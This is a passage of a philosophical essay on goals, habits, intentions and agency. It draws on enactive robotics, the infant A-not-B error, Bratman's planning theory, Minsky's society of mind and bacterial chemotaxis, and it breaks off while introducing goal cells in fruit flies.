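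Habits also formed without training. Egbert and Barandiaran gave a robot 5,000 nodes from random walks and started it repeatedly from random positions. It settled into a few recurring movements, which they sorted by eye into five kinds, including a square with rounded corners around the lamp. Some habits in other runs were temporary, such as one robot's tight loops, which drifted toward the lamp until a different habit took over. In a later model, from *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box*, a robot's senses also limited which habits could form, so robots with vision developed different habits from robots with hearing.

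The robots received no reward and had no stored target, yet at least one of them recovered its pattern after a disturbance. Recovery alone doesn't show that the habit gives the robot a standard of success. The path across the field also maintains itself through use, and nobody thinks it has the goal of being walked on. Barandiaran and Rama concede that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject. They think that norms for the agent arise only when many habits depend on each other, as organs do. The man's cigarette, for example, goes with his coffee, his break at eleven and the colleagues he smokes with. Egbert and Barandiaran leave open whether one habit would be enough to create such norms.

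### Why a goal isn't simply an attractor

An attractor is a state or pattern toward which a changing system settles from a range of starting points, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. Many scientists and philosophers have defined goals as attractors, but Barandiaran and Rama point out that this definition makes failure impossible. If a goal is whatever state a system ends up in, then a man who sets out for Edinburgh and breaks down in York had York as his goal, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. Goals also tend to go away once we reach them, whereas the marble stays at the bottom of the bowl. A thirsty woman, for example, has a drink and then does something else.

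Barandiaran and Rama propose that a goal is a constraint on a network of sensorimotor loops, meaning that it limits what the parts of the network do. The woman's goal of having a drink makes her walk to the fridge, open the door and reach for a bottle in that order, and would make her try the tap if the fridge were empty. The goal isn't any one of these movements, not even the last. They compare this to a ball rolling on an elastic sheet. The slopes guide the ball, but its weight also changes the slopes. A goal is an attractor only for a while, and reaching it reshapes the sheet so that the agent moves on. They add that the agent isn't the ball, since an agent helps to shape the sheet.

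This allows for unreachable goals. A migrating bird may fly to a breeding ground that climate change has ruined, and a musician may dream of playing in a concert hall that no longer exists. The constraint is part of how the bird or the musician is organised now, so the destination doesn't have to exist. It is less clear what makes the musician's constraint about that hall and not just about playing well. A representation of the hall would explain it, and Barandiaran and Rama don't rule this out, since they say different schools may describe an agent's readiness for future outcomes as dispositions, representations or "virtualities".

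In Barandiaran and Rama's account, goals also nest within larger goals. In their main example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in his favourite kind of glass. He needs both the drink and the glass, but there are several ways to get each. He finds no ginger ale in the fridge or the pantry, so he gives up on the house and tries a shop, then a café, which has some. If every way of getting it had failed, the goal above it would have failed too, and he might have settled for another way to feel at home at the party. Barandiaran and Rama put the maintenance of the person's whole organisation of behaviour, which is roughly his identity, at the top of this hierarchy.

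This account fits the woman who runs into a burning house to save a child better than a hierarchy that ends in blood pressure and body temperature. Leaving the child behind might destroy the commitments that make her who she is. But she could die in the fire, and then she would maintain nothing, so "self-maintenance" is still a strange name for what she is trying to do.

### Starting, adjusting and stopping

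Barandiaran and Rama set three requirements for goal-directed behaviour. The goal must shape the behaviour from the start, which they call initiation. Someone who finds a 50-euro note in the street wasn't walking there to find it, but does bend down to pick it up. The agent must also be able to adjust while acting, either by compensating for small disturbances such as wind or by switching to another method when something blocks the way. These abilities are close to Nagel's persistence and plasticity.

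They add a requirement to Nagel's about when an agent stops pursuing a goal. An agent that succeeds should stop and move on to something else. Braitenberg's aggressive cart doesn't do this, since its motors would keep running after it hit the lamp. An agent that fails should adjust its method, try another or give up in favour of a different goal. Repeated behaviour may or may not be directed at a goal. Someone who knocks several times on a door is trying to get an answer, whereas a faulty washing machine that keeps running the same programme isn't trying to do anything. An agent must be disposed to do all of these things, though it doesn't have to do them all on every occasion.

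### Reaching for the wrong place

Barandiaran and Rama test these requirements on a mistake infants make. *Habituation and Dishabituation in Motor Behavior* describes a common version of the experiment. A box has two wells with lids, A and B. While an infant watches, the experimenter hides a toy in A, waits briefly and pushes the box within reach. The infant usually uncovers the toy. After six rounds, the experimenter hides the toy in B, again in full view. Infants from about 7 to 10 months old typically still reach for A, while older ones reach for B.

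The psychologist Jean Piaget, who discovered this "A-not-B error", took it to show that infants don't yet understand that objects continue to exist independently of the infants' own actions. But the error depends heavily on how long the infant has to wait. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* reports that Harris found more errors in 10-month-olds after a five-second delay than after none. *A Pragmatic Turn in the Study of Early Executive Functions* describes work by Adele Diamond in which infants who had been making the error stopped when she cut the delay to two or three seconds. A few seconds' difference in delay shouldn't change what infants understand about objects. Diamond proposed that infants have to remember B during the delay and inhibit the reach to A that has worked before, and that both abilities are still weak.

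In *The dynamics of embodiment* (2001), Esther Thelen, Linda Smith and two colleagues explained the error without assuming that infants have a faulty concept of objects. They argued that the same processes produce correct and incorrect reaches. Seeing the toy go into B pulls the infant's reach toward B, but this pull fades. Earlier reaches have left a motor memory that pulls toward A. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pull toward B starts at 10 and halves every two seconds, while the pull toward A stays at 4. After two seconds the pull toward B is still stronger, at 5 to 4, but after four seconds the pull toward A is stronger, at 4 to 2.5. More rounds at A would strengthen the pull toward A, and experiments have found that they make the error more likely.

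Infants also do much better if they sit for the A trials and stand for the B trials, presumably because the old reach no longer fits their posture. According to *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, researchers have produced the error in two-year-olds by making the reaching harder, and it occurs even when there is no hidden toy for the infant to have the wrong idea about.

These results are strong evidence against Piaget's explanation but much weaker evidence against Diamond's. An infant who has learned to reach for one lid may need to inhibit that reach whether or not there is a toy beneath it. Diamond's account and Thelen and Smith's both involve a fading memory of B and a lasting tendency toward A, and they differ mainly over whether a separate process normally holds the tendency back. The effect of standing up favours Thelen and Smith, since it isn't obvious why standing should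 improve a baby's inhibition. Infants rarely make the error when experimenters measure where they look instead of where they reach. Diamond can explain this by saying that infants know where the toy is but control their arms poorly, while Thelen and Smith can say that infants have not formed a comparable habit of looking.

Barandiaran and Rama follow Thelen and Smith, but they want to explain why reaching for A is a mistake. If goals were just attractors, A would be the infant's goal, because the reach settles there, and the reach would be a success. But infants look at the people around them more after searching in the wrong place, a sign that they expected something else, and most start searching correctly after several more rounds. Psychologists have told Barandiaran and Rama that some infants go straight from A to B, but there is little published research on what infants do just after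 the error. Barandiaran and Rama conclude that the goal is the toy, and that the infant makes the error by failing to coordinate looking, which follows the toy, with reaching, which follows the habit.

This seems a good way to identify the goal when there is a toy, but it works less well without one, because infants still go back to A even though there is nothing to find.

### Fields around the guided part

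In *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), the philosopher Gunnar Babcock and the biologist Daniel McShea think that a system is goal-directed when a larger field surrounds a smaller part and directs it, so guidance comes from outside the thing that has the goal. A dung beetle, for example, rolls its ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line so that other beetles can't steal it. It keeps its course over stones and through grass by using the pattern of polarised light in the sky. When experimenters fitted beetles with small shields that hid the sky, the beetles got lost. The beetle's brain is necessary too, but Babcock and McShea argue that nothing inside it can supply new information about which way to go.

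On this theory, a goal doesn't require life or self-maintenance. Babcock and McShea count a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed because a gravitational field guides it to the bottom. They reserve agency for systems that contain both the field and the part it guides. A swimmer carried from shore by a strong current isn't exercising agency, but one who swims out to escape noisy children is, because her wish for quiet, a large pattern of activity in her brain, directs the smaller parts that control her muscles. By the same reasoning, a hurricane has a little agency because its rotation shapes its eye. More layers of fields inside a system generally mean more agency. Light from the sky reduces a beetle's agency, and a beetle that can't see the sky has more control over where it goes, even though it wanders aimlessly.

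The experiment with the shields doesn't establish that the goal is in the sky. One beetle can head north and another south under the same light. A beetle can use the light to tell which way it is facing, but something in the beetle has to determine which way it should face, and Babcock and McShea themselves mention neurons that store a "snapshot" of the sky. Powers would call the light a perception and the stored heading a reference value, and he would expect a beetle to lose control when someone covers its eyes. The falling rock is a worse problem because it is hardly different from the marble in the bowl, and a theory on which both have goals loses most of the distinctions people wanted the word "goal" to make.

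### What natural selection explains

Other critics think biology does not need the concept of organisms' "agency" at all. They argue that feedback at many scales, from genes to whole tissues, explains how organisms behave, and that natural selection explains why this feedback tends to promote survival and reproduction. The only goals they accept are those that people, and perhaps some other animals with complex brains, represent to themselves. When a cut heals, for example, signalling molecules control clotting, inflammation and the growth of new skin. Adding that the body has the goal of healing does not help predict when a wound will fail to heal.

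They also doubt that anyone can test the claim that an organism "as a whole" regulates its parts. An experimenter can change a cell's temperature or remove one of its proteins, but can't change the whole cell without changing its parts. This objection is fair against biologists who say that mechanisms can't explain agency, but weaker against Barandiaran and colleagues, who define agency by how processes depend on each other. An experimenter can test such dependence by stopping one process at a time and seeing which others deteriorate.

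Reproduction is a more serious difficulty for the organisational approach. Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so frantically that they become anaemic, bleed internally and die soon after the breeding season. Males that researchers keep away from females live longer. The mating males are failing badly by the standard of self-maintenance but doing well by the standard of natural selection, provided that they leave more offspring. Similarly, some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently mistaking the shiny surface for water. This looks like a clear mistake, but it harms the eggs rather than the insect that laid them. A defender of the approach could say that the mating or the egg-laying maintains a larger system, such as the lineage, but then the standard of success no longer comes from the individual animal.

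Natural selection doesn't settle what an animal's goals are either. It may explain why the insect looks for shiny horizontal surfaces, but the insect could be looking for water or just for a certain kind of reflection. The same uncertainty applies to the plankton that follow the light. To find out which goal an animal has, we have to examine the animal.

### Goals and interests

Barandiaran and colleagues treat "norm" and "goal" as interchangeable in the simplest cases, but their own kitten example suggests that they shouldn't. A kitten has an interest in warmth, meaning that it is better off warm. If its mother warms it while it sleeps, it still has that interest but isn't pursuing warmth as a goal.

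A system may also have a goal without a matching interest. A hunger striker refuses food on purpose, although eating would make him healthier. Barandiaran and Rama can answer that fasting maintains his identity, though it harms his body. Toto, the robot that found its way to a storeroom by activating a node on its map, is harder for them to explain. It could end up in the wrong place, but that made it no better or worse off.

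Barandiaran and Rama would say that Toto served someone else's purpose and had none of its own, because its destination came from the person who pressed the button. They may be right about whose purpose it was, but that doesn't explain why the storeroom, rather than the corridor, was the right place. The excited node explains that, and would even if Toto had chosen the destination by chance. Self-maintenance isn't among the requirements for starting, adjusting and stopping either. Barandiaran and Rama add it separately, to explain why success and failure matter to the agent.

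Self-maintenance therefore seems a better account of interests than of goals. It explains why starvation is bad for a dog, while a dead battery is inconvenient for a robot's owner but not bad for the robot. It also helps explain many of the goals animals have. But an agent can have goals that make no difference to its survival, such as finishing a crossword.

Having an intention requires more than having a goal. Barandiaran and Rama reserve "intentional agency" for an agent that can reorganise its own goals by committing to some of them and changing its priorities. They think the infant who reaches for A wants the toy but has little of this ability. They don't explain where the ability comes from, and a self-maintaining web of habits seems an unlikely source. A man who gives up smoking, for example, has to act against the habits that link smoking to his coffee, his break at eleven and the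 colleagues he smokes with.

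## Intentions as the work of a planning subject

Planning theorists would say that a man gives up smoking by committing to quitting and arranging the rest of his life around that commitment. They begin their case against reducing this to feedback by observing that a person's body contains many feedback loops whose results are not that person's doing.

### The pupil and the spider

When the light fades, your retina senses the change and muscles in your iris widen the pupils, letting more light in. If someone shines a torch at you, the pupils shrink again. This is a negative feedback loop, and it would pass Powers's test for control. But you don't widen your pupils intentionally, the way you open your eyes.

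The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used this example in his essay "The Problem of Action" (1978). He accepted that such movements can be purposive. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, quotes his two-part definition. Something must adjust the behaviour to make up for forces that would otherwise throw it off course, and whatever explains the adjustments must be different from whatever explains the disturbance. The second part resembles Nagel's requirement of orthogonality. The pupil seems to meet both requirements, but for Frankfurt a movement is an action only if the person guides it, and a "local process" in the body guides the pupil.

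So feedback isn't sufficient for action. But a control theorist can say that the loop in the eye has its own reference value, so the example doesn't show that a goal requires more than feedback. She then has to explain why some loops' goals are the person's goals and other loops' goals are not.

In other respects Frankfurt's idea of guidance suits control theory well. In his example, a driver coasts downhill without touching the controls because he is satisfied with the car's speed and direction. He is still guiding the car because he is ready to step in. A heating system is in the same position when the room is already at 20 degrees. Frankfurt also thought that causal theories such as Davidson's focus on the wrong time. *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance* (Aguilar, 2020) explains that these theories define an action by what came before it, so a movement would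 still count as an action even if the desire and belief disappeared just as it began. A control loop, by contrast, has to keep working for as long as the movement lasts.

Kelley, in *A Control Theory of Action*, contrasts a leopard, which corrects its course throughout a kill, with a frog that flicks its tongue at a fly. Like the snake's strike in the 1943 paper, the flick isn't corrected once it starts. If the frog acts, as Kelley thinks it does, then action doesn't require correction during the movement.

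Frankfurt did not think that guidance required anything like human deliberation. A spider acts when it walks across its web, but not when you pick it up and move it across. He thought that people show the same contrast between acting and being moved, so an explanation of it can't rely on concepts that don't apply to spiders. *Mind and Reality Lecture 11* lays out the argument that, since spiders act without having intentions, intention can't be what separates human actions from things that merely happen to people.

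In the next lecture, *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, the lecturer says he looked up the research after a first-year student doubted his claim that spiders lack intentions. In one experiment, a jumping spider of the genus *Portia* stood on a pole from which it could see a lure on one of two ramps. To reach the lure, the spider had to climb down, losing sight of the lure, and then climb the correct one of two other poles. Sometimes it had to walk past the wrong pole first, or set off directly away from the lure. The spiders chose the correct pole significantly more often than the wrong one.

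Taking a detour is not the same as having an intention, but after this result it seems rash to assume that spiders have no intentions. The lecture also raises a problem for that assumption, since if spiders guide their walking with a simpler kind of state than intention, the contrast in their lives may only resemble the contrast in ours. I think the argument still supports the weaker conclusion that an animal can guide its own movements without being able to plan something like a holiday. A planning theorist can accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one can treat the standard theory as an account of intentional agency and leave room for simpler kinds of agency.

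### A wedding in Lisbon

Suppose that on 3 March a woman decides to go to her brother's wedding in Lisbon on 12 April. Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) describes what such a decision does for her until the wedding.

Like the decision to take the 8.15 train, her intention to go to the wedding settles a question. It also persists, so she doesn't reconsider it every morning, although she would if she broke her leg. It gives her problems to solve, such as how to get time off and who will feed the cat. She can solve them one at a time, and on 3 March she needn't know which bus she will take to the church. Finally, it rules things out. When a friend offers her a concert ticket for 12 April, she turns it down without weighing the concert against the wedding. According to Bratman, her intentions have to be consistent with each other and with what she believes. Her desires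 don't have to be, since she can want to go to both events.

Bratman used these functions to separate what people intend from what they merely expect. In his example, one bomber pilot intends to kill children to terrorise the enemy. Another intends to destroy a munitions factory and knows that the bombs will also kill children in the school next door. If each could order a troop movement that would cause the enemy to evacuate the school, the first pilot would have a reason not to, because it would ruin his plan, while the second would have no such reason. Powers's test gives the same result, since only the first pilot would act to cancel a change in the number of children at the school. So control theorists already have a way to detect part of what Bratman describes.

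Feedback loops that store no commitments can handle much of the work on the day of a trip, such as steering a suitcase through a crowd. They can also settle a question for the moment, as when the smell of a wolf stops a deer from feeding. But the robot Herbert could not have carried out a plan to go to Lisbon, because its modules kept information for no more than three seconds.

Making a choice last takes some memory, but one bit can be enough. Many thermostats switch a boiler on at 19 degrees and off at 21. At 20 degrees, the boiler stays as it was, on or off, so the last "decision" holds until the temperature reaches the other threshold.

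Ruling out the concert is harder. As with Kirsh's lunch voucher, a designer could add an inhibiting link for each possible conflict, but thirty kinds of engagement form 435 pairs. The links would also usually be wrong, because a concert conflicts with a wedding only if they are on the same day. A diary needs only one entry for each engagement, because she can compare the date in that entry with the date of any other event, including one nobody had thought of when she wrote the entry.

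She could keep the diary outside her head by sticking the plane ticket to the fridge and looking at it every morning, much as Brooks's robots sensed the world instead of storing a model of it. Feedback loops that use the ticket still depend on a stored commitment. Finding means to an end and keeping plans consistent both require the commitment to be in a form that many other processes can use.

### The disappearing agent

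According to the "standard story" of action, a woman's desire and belief cause her intention to buy a plane ticket, and that intention makes her hand click "buy". In 1992 the philosopher David Velleman objected that this story has no agent in it. Things happen inside the woman, and her hand moves, but she herself doesn't seem to do anything.

Some of Velleman's evidence came from cases where people feel that they are only watching their own behaviour. An addict goes to his dealer because he wants heroin and believes the dealer has some. On the standard story this is an action like any other, but the addict may not feel that he is taking part in it. Frankfurt had suggested that a person takes part when he also wants the desire to move him, but the addict can disown this second desire too. Velleman therefore looked for a motive that nobody could disown while still acting. He proposed the desire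 to act in accordance with reasons, because anyone who asks whether there is a good reason to have that desire is already acting on it.

Speaks (2004), in *Velleman's self-referential theory of action*, finds an ambiguity in Velleman's desire to act for reasons. It could be a desire to act for the best reasons, but people can lose that desire and still be agents, as when they order a fourth drink against their better judgment. It could also be a desire to act for some reason or other, which nobody can lose, but this doesn't help a person choose between two courses of action that each have something in their favour.

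Bratman gives the agent's role to policies about which desires to treat as reasons. A woman might have a policy of never giving weight to spite. He thinks such policies represent her standpoint because they help make her the same agent over time. The philosopher Alfred Mele thinks it is a mistake to look for something that plays the agent's role, because desires don't deliberate or decide as agents do. On his view, the agent is just the human being who acts, and the addict does take part in his own actions, though in a defective way.

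McAdam (2007), in *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, thinks that Velleman and Bratman started with the wrong case. A bear reaching for food has no policies about its desires, yet it moves itself, and the standard story has just as much trouble accounting for the bear's own part in the movement. McAdam compares the animal to an American football team, which scores when its quarterback throws the ball and a receiver carries it into the end zone, because the rules give the players roles in something the team does. Similarly, he holds, the function of desire is to pursue the good of the whole animal, so the movements that desire causes are the animal's own. But widening the pupil is also good for the whole animal. McAdam gives desire the special role because it tracks what is good when the animal chooses and acts, but this relies on the idea of acting, and the pupil example has already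 made it unclear what counts as acting.

The philosopher Tyler Burge, writing in 2009, attributes the agent's part in an action to the whole organism. Even a paramecium, a single cell, acts in a primitive sense when it swims, because the whole organism behaves in a coordinated way that serves its needs. This criterion excludes the pupil's movements. But action can't just depend on how much of the body moves. Buehler, in *Guidance of Visual Attention*, mentions a spider whose legs all contract when it touches something toxic. Most of the spider moves, but it isn't guiding the movement. Burge can reply that the animal's central capacities must coordinate the movement, but that leaves open what those capacities are.

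Buehler tries to answer this for primates. A macaque looking for raspberries moves its attention around a bush. If something bright appears at the edge of its vision, its attention jumps there whether or not this helps the search. Psychologists attribute the jump to a fast system that responds only to how conspicuous things are. The search also involves an executive system, which divides up a limited supply of processing and memory. It switches between tasks, keeps relevant information available and suppresses distractions. Buehler proposes that the macaque guides its attention when the executive system controls the process. He doesn't claim to have shown that all action works this way, and he suspects that simpler animals have other kinds of central structures.

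The philosopher Helen Steward argues in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) that agents have a power that no arrangement of inner events could amount to. She holds that an animal that acts could also have refrained, and that nothing settles beforehand which it will do. On her view, if the past fixed everything, there would be no actions.

| Who gives the answer | What does the agent's part | Compatible with reduction? |
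|---|---|---|
| Velleman | The desire to act for reasons | Yes. He wants to explain the agent's role by events inside her. |
| Bratman | Policies about which desires count as reasons | Yes, if loops can store the policies and apply them |
| Burge | The coordinated organism | Probably, but not if the loops are merely side by side |
| Buehler | An executive system that allocates resources | Yes. The system may consist of many mechanisms. |
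| Steward | A power to act or refrain | No |

*Naturalising Agent Causation* (Potter and Mitchell, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of reduction. Horizontal reduction credits what the whole organism does to one of its parts, such as a particular belief. Vertical reduction describes the whole organism in finer detail. The problem of the disappearing agent is a good objection to horizontal reduction, because a woman's belief about flights is only part of her. It is a much weaker objection to vertical reduction, because a description of all her feedback loops and how they connect still describes the woman, just as a description of hydrogen and oxygen atoms bonded together still describes water.

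Potter and Mitchell reject both kinds of reduction. They argue, among other things, that an organism is a pattern that persists while its atoms are replaced. But a description of loops already describes a pattern, and no one proposed identifying the woman's goals with particular atoms.

The philosopher Jennifer Hornsby would abandon the standard story rather than repair it. In *Agency and Alienation* she imagines Jane, who learns everything about the nerve signals involved when a man moves his arm, from an account that never mentions the man. Jane knows how the arm comes to move but can't find anyone moving it. Hornsby proposes instead that a person raises her arm when she tries to and thereby exercises her capacity to raise it. She admits that this is circular but thinks it instructive. It does explain what goes wrong if a scientist intervenes and makes the arm rise, because then the person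 hasn't exercised her capacity. But Jane may be unable to find the man because her account is incomplete. She would have a better chance if it also covered his body, his surroundings and what he was keeping track of.

### From "get the cup" to the hand

If an intention is something like a sentence, it is unclear how it moves a hand. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts the plan for a holiday, which may have steps such as booking a hotel, with the motor plan for reaching a cup, which specifies how far to extend the elbow and how wide to open the grip. The words "get the cup" don't determine these details, because countless combinations of joint movements would get it. The motor system has to select one, and it seems to do so by predicting the results of possible commands and favouring those that take less effort or produce smoother movements.

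The two plans also differ in format. You can describe a route through a city in sentences or draw it as a line on a map, but you can't put part of the line into a sentence. An intention and a motor representation both specify what an action is to achieve, and they usually agree. In 2014 the philosophers Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia used the term "interface problem" for the problem of explaining this agreement without putting it down to luck.

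Their own solution is that an intention can refer to an action the way pointing does. Someone who says "go this way" while tracing a line on a map uses the line to show the route instead of describing it in words. Similarly, an intention may amount to "do *that*", where a motor representation determines what "that" is. The two then agree because the motor representation supplies part of the intention's content.

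Myrto Mylopoulos and Elisabeth Pacherie objected in 2017 that an intention can point to a motor representation only if one already exists. If the woman intends to get the cup, we still need to know why she forms a representation of grasping rather than of waving. They explain this with motor schemas, stored outlines of practised movements with gaps for details such as the object's size. With practice, a person forms a concept of an action that is linked to its schema, and an intention that uses the concept activates the schema. Perception then fills in the gaps. A figure-skating fan may know what a triple axel is but be unable to intend one in this way, because her concept comes from watching and isn't linked to a schema.

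This second proposal seems better for familiar actions, because it explains how the intention leads to the movement. It also fits a reductive account, since a learned link between a concept and a schema is not mysterious. Google's two-part robot controller has learned such a link between words and movements from examples. This shows that the difference between the two formats doesn't prevent such a link in principle, though it doesn't show that people learn one the same way.

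The interface is a problem for control theorists too. One loop can easily set another's reference when both deal in quantities, such as a car's position in the lane and the angle of its steering wheel. But a reference like "be at the wedding" is not a quantity. At some level of the hierarchy it has to become a set of distances and angles, and saying that one loop sets another's reference doesn't explain how that happens.

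### Minsky's society

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave the fullest answer to the planning view in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He proposed that a mind consists of many small, mindless processes, which he called agents. His first example is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder switches on Add, which puts one more block on the tower. Add switches on Find, Get and Put, and these switch on still simpler agents for seeing, moving and grasping. Builder only turns other agents on and off at the right times, but together the agents build the tower.

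Yin likewise describes organisms as collections of negative feedback systems, but Minsky had more to say about distant goals. His "difference-engine", an idea he took from the early computer programs of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, contains a description of a situation that doesn't yet exist. Each difference between this description and the actual situation activates an agent that tends to reduce it. This is negative feedback, as in a thermostat, but the target is a described situation instead of a temperature. For example, if the tower should have five blocks and has three, the missing blocks activate the agent Add.

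Minsky also explained how commitments survive temptation. Builder has a rival, Wrecker, whose goal is to knock the tower down. Both belong to a larger agent, Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep. When two agents within Play are deadlocked, Play weakens and one of its rivals takes over, so a conflict between Builder and Wrecker may end with the child going for a snack. The same mechanism would end the deadlock between the heater and the cooler, but it would not determine whether heating or cooling was right.

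In another of his examples, he is getting sleepy while working on a problem and imagines that a rival professor is about to solve it first. The thought makes him angry and keeps him awake. One process used another to hold off a third, without an order from any executive. The man giving up smoking may do something similar by telling all his colleagues, because he will then be embarrassed if they see him smoke.

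Minsky's approach also avoids a regress. If we explain the woman's sensible behaviour by a planner in her head that studies the situation and decides what to do, we then have to explain the planner's sensible behaviour, and a second planner inside the first would need a third. Gilbert Ryle made the related point in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that if every intelligent act needed an intelligent act of planning before it, nobody could ever begin. Dennett, like Minsky, avoids the regress by dividing the planner into parts that are each stupider than the whole, and dividing those again until they are simple enough for a machine to replace.

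The regress argument refutes a planner that has all the abilities it was supposed to explain. It doesn't refute Bratman, because his planner is the woman herself and not something inside her. He also doesn't think that every act needs a plan. A milder version of the worry is that some philosophers give intentions so many functions that a state performing them all by itself would be something like a little agent. Mele lists starting and sustaining action, guiding and monitoring it, coordinating a person's behaviour with other people's, and both prompting and ending practical reasoning. Aguilar remarks that it is hard to imagine a single type of mental state with more functions.

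### Planning on imagined input

The last part of the reductionist's reply is that planning also consists of feedback loops, which run on imagined instead of real input. There is a plausible mechanism for this. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also makes a copy, called an efference copy, and uses it to predict what the movement will feel like. If something blocks the command but lets the prediction through, the brain receives the expected results of a movement that never took place. It can respond to them as it would to real ones, and repeat this through a series of steps. In the 1970s, Powers similarly suggested that a loop can send its reference signal straight back as if it were a perception, which he called imagination.

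Suppose the woman wants to be at the airport by 9.00. She imagines taking the 8.15 train, which would arrive at 9.40, 40 minutes too late. She then imagines taking the 7.15, which would arrive at 8.40, early enough. Like a thermostat, she made adjustments until the error was gone, but she adjusted the train time in her head and predicted the arrival times from what she knows about trains.

The example also shows that, besides feedback, the loop needs a model of the trains, which is a representation, and a way to compare alternatives. With three flights, four ways of getting to the airport and two neighbours who could feed the cat, she has 24 possible plans, and several may have no error at all. To choose the best, something has to keep one plan in memory while she tries out another, and then compare the two. Something also has to store the chosen plan until April.

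A reductionist can build each of these from simple parts, much as Matarić did with Toto's map. But once the parts include a model, a way to compare imagined outcomes and a lasting record of the choice, they together are what planning theorists were describing. So this reply, like the account of the Self by Killeen and colleagues, reduces planning without eliminating it.

Most of what Bratman says about intentions survives this. The functions are real, and some of them require a stored commitment. But the assumption that one state performs them all may be wrong. The woman's trip to Lisbon might depend on a memory in her head, a ticket on the fridge, an alarm on her phone and a habit of checking her diary before she says yes to anything. She may still get there if she loses one of these, and it would be hard to say which of them was her intention.

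The demand that intentions be consistent is harder to reconstruct from feedback loops. A heater and a cooler working against each other in one room waste power, but neither has made a mistake. A woman who plans to be in Lisbon and at a concert at home on the same evening has made a mistake, even weeks before the plans could interfere with each other. Bratman explains this mainly on practical grounds, since conflicting plans can't all succeed. A reductionist can give the same explanation and add a process that searches the diary for clashes.

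But the process has to search the right diary. If the woman's neighbour plans to go to the concert on 12 April, nobody has made a mistake. The woman's plans have to fit with each other because they are all hers, so the demand for consistency assumes that we know where one agent stops and another begins. Bratman thinks plans help to draw this boundary by connecting what a person does at different times. Plans can't draw all of it, because a couple planning a holiday together also have to make their plans fit, and they are still two people.

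## Whether animals pursue goals without representing them

If a spider can guide its walking without making plans, it might still store a representation of where it is going, or it might have only feedback loops that tend to take it to useful places. Behaviour alone often can't show which is true, but biologists have traced the mechanisms in a few species closely enough to check. The useful questions about each species are what the animal holds constant, what it represents, and what would have to change inside it for its goal to change.

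### How a bacterium finds food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating several thin filaments. When the motors all turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle and drive the cell forward for about a second. Biologists call this a run. When some motors reverse, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new and largely random direction. The cell can't steer toward food, but it tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, is rising. Runs toward the source therefore last longer, and the cell drifts toward it.

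Receptors on the cell's surface control the tumbling. Active receptors send a chemical signal that makes the motors reverse. Aspartate makes the receptors less active, so the cell tumbles less often. A slower process then undoes this effect. One enzyme makes the receptors more active by attaching small chemical tags called methyl groups, and another enzyme removes the tags. After a sudden rise in aspartate, the receptors gain methyl groups until their activity returns to its original level. The cell then tumbles as often as before, even though there is more aspartate around it.

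Barkai and Leibler explained in *Robustness in Simple Biochemical Networks* (1997) how this return can be so exact. In their model, the first enzyme works at a constant rate and the second removes methyl groups only from active receptors. Let *m* be the number of methyl groups on the receptors and *A* the receptors' activity. In simplified form:

dm/dt = r − bA

Here *r* and *b* are constants. The number of methyl groups stops changing only when A = r/b. With r = 1 and b = 3, activity settles at a third of its maximum whatever the concentration of aspartate, which doesn't appear in the formula. Yi and colleagues pointed out in 2000 that this is integral feedback, in which a controller adds up its past errors, so the correction keeps growing as long as any error remains. The heating system with a gain of 100 settled at 19.7 degrees, but an integral controller would have reached 20.

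Alon and colleagues tested the model in living bacteria in 1999 by making cells produce much more or much less of the first enzyme. This changed the cells' usual rate of tumbling and the time they took to adapt by a lot. But after a rise in attractant, the cells still returned almost exactly to the rate they had before the rise.

The loop holds receptor activity constant, which is very different from the goal of reaching food. It even works against the cell's progress. The cell tumbles less as it moves up a gradient only because methylation lags a few seconds behind changes in aspartate concentration. If the correction were instantaneous, receptor activity would never change and the cell would wander at random.

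The reference value and the apparent goal can also change separately. Cells with more of the first enzyme have a different reference value but swim toward the same chemicals. If an engineer altered the receptors to bind a different chemical, the cell would swim toward that chemical, with its reference value unchanged. A control theorist can reply that the relevant loop runs through the water, since the cell swims, senses whether the concentration is rising and tumbles if it isn't. That loop is a better candidate, but the cell, like Braitenberg's cart, has no reference signal for it.

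The methyl groups may represent the recent aspartate level, because they lag behind changes in it and so record roughly what it was a few seconds ago. The cell responds to the difference between that level and the current one. But this record contains nothing about where the cell is going.

The philosopher Fermín Fulda argues in *Natural Agency* (2017) that bacteria are agents even though they do not think. He thinks people have assumed that agency requires cognition, so they have to conclude that bacteria either are automata or think. Fulda defines agency as an organism's capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities and obstacles in its surroundings. In his view, bacteria respond too adaptively to be mere machines, but they lack the open-ended flexibility of animals that think.

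One reply is that *E. coli* responds to certain molecules, whether or not they are useful to it. The biochemist Julius Adler showed in 1969 that it swims toward some chemicals that it can hardly use as food and ignores others that it feeds on. Fulda could answer that a creature can respond to an opportunity through an unreliable sign, as insects do when they lay eggs on car bonnets. This is reasonable, but the bacterium's response then counts as a mistake because the bacterium needs food, and nothing that guides its swimming detects that need. The bacterium has an interest in food, but its goal, if it has one, seems closer to "more aspartate", which also predicts its behaviour better. Brooks's account of goals fits this case well.

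### A direction stored in a fly's brain

Researchers have found cells in the fruit fly *Drosophila* that encode a goal. They fix a fly in place on an air-supported ball, which turns under its feet as it walks. A bright bar on a surrounding screen moves as the fly turns, much as the sun would appear to. The flies often pick a direction, seemingly at random, and walk that way for hundreds of body lengths.

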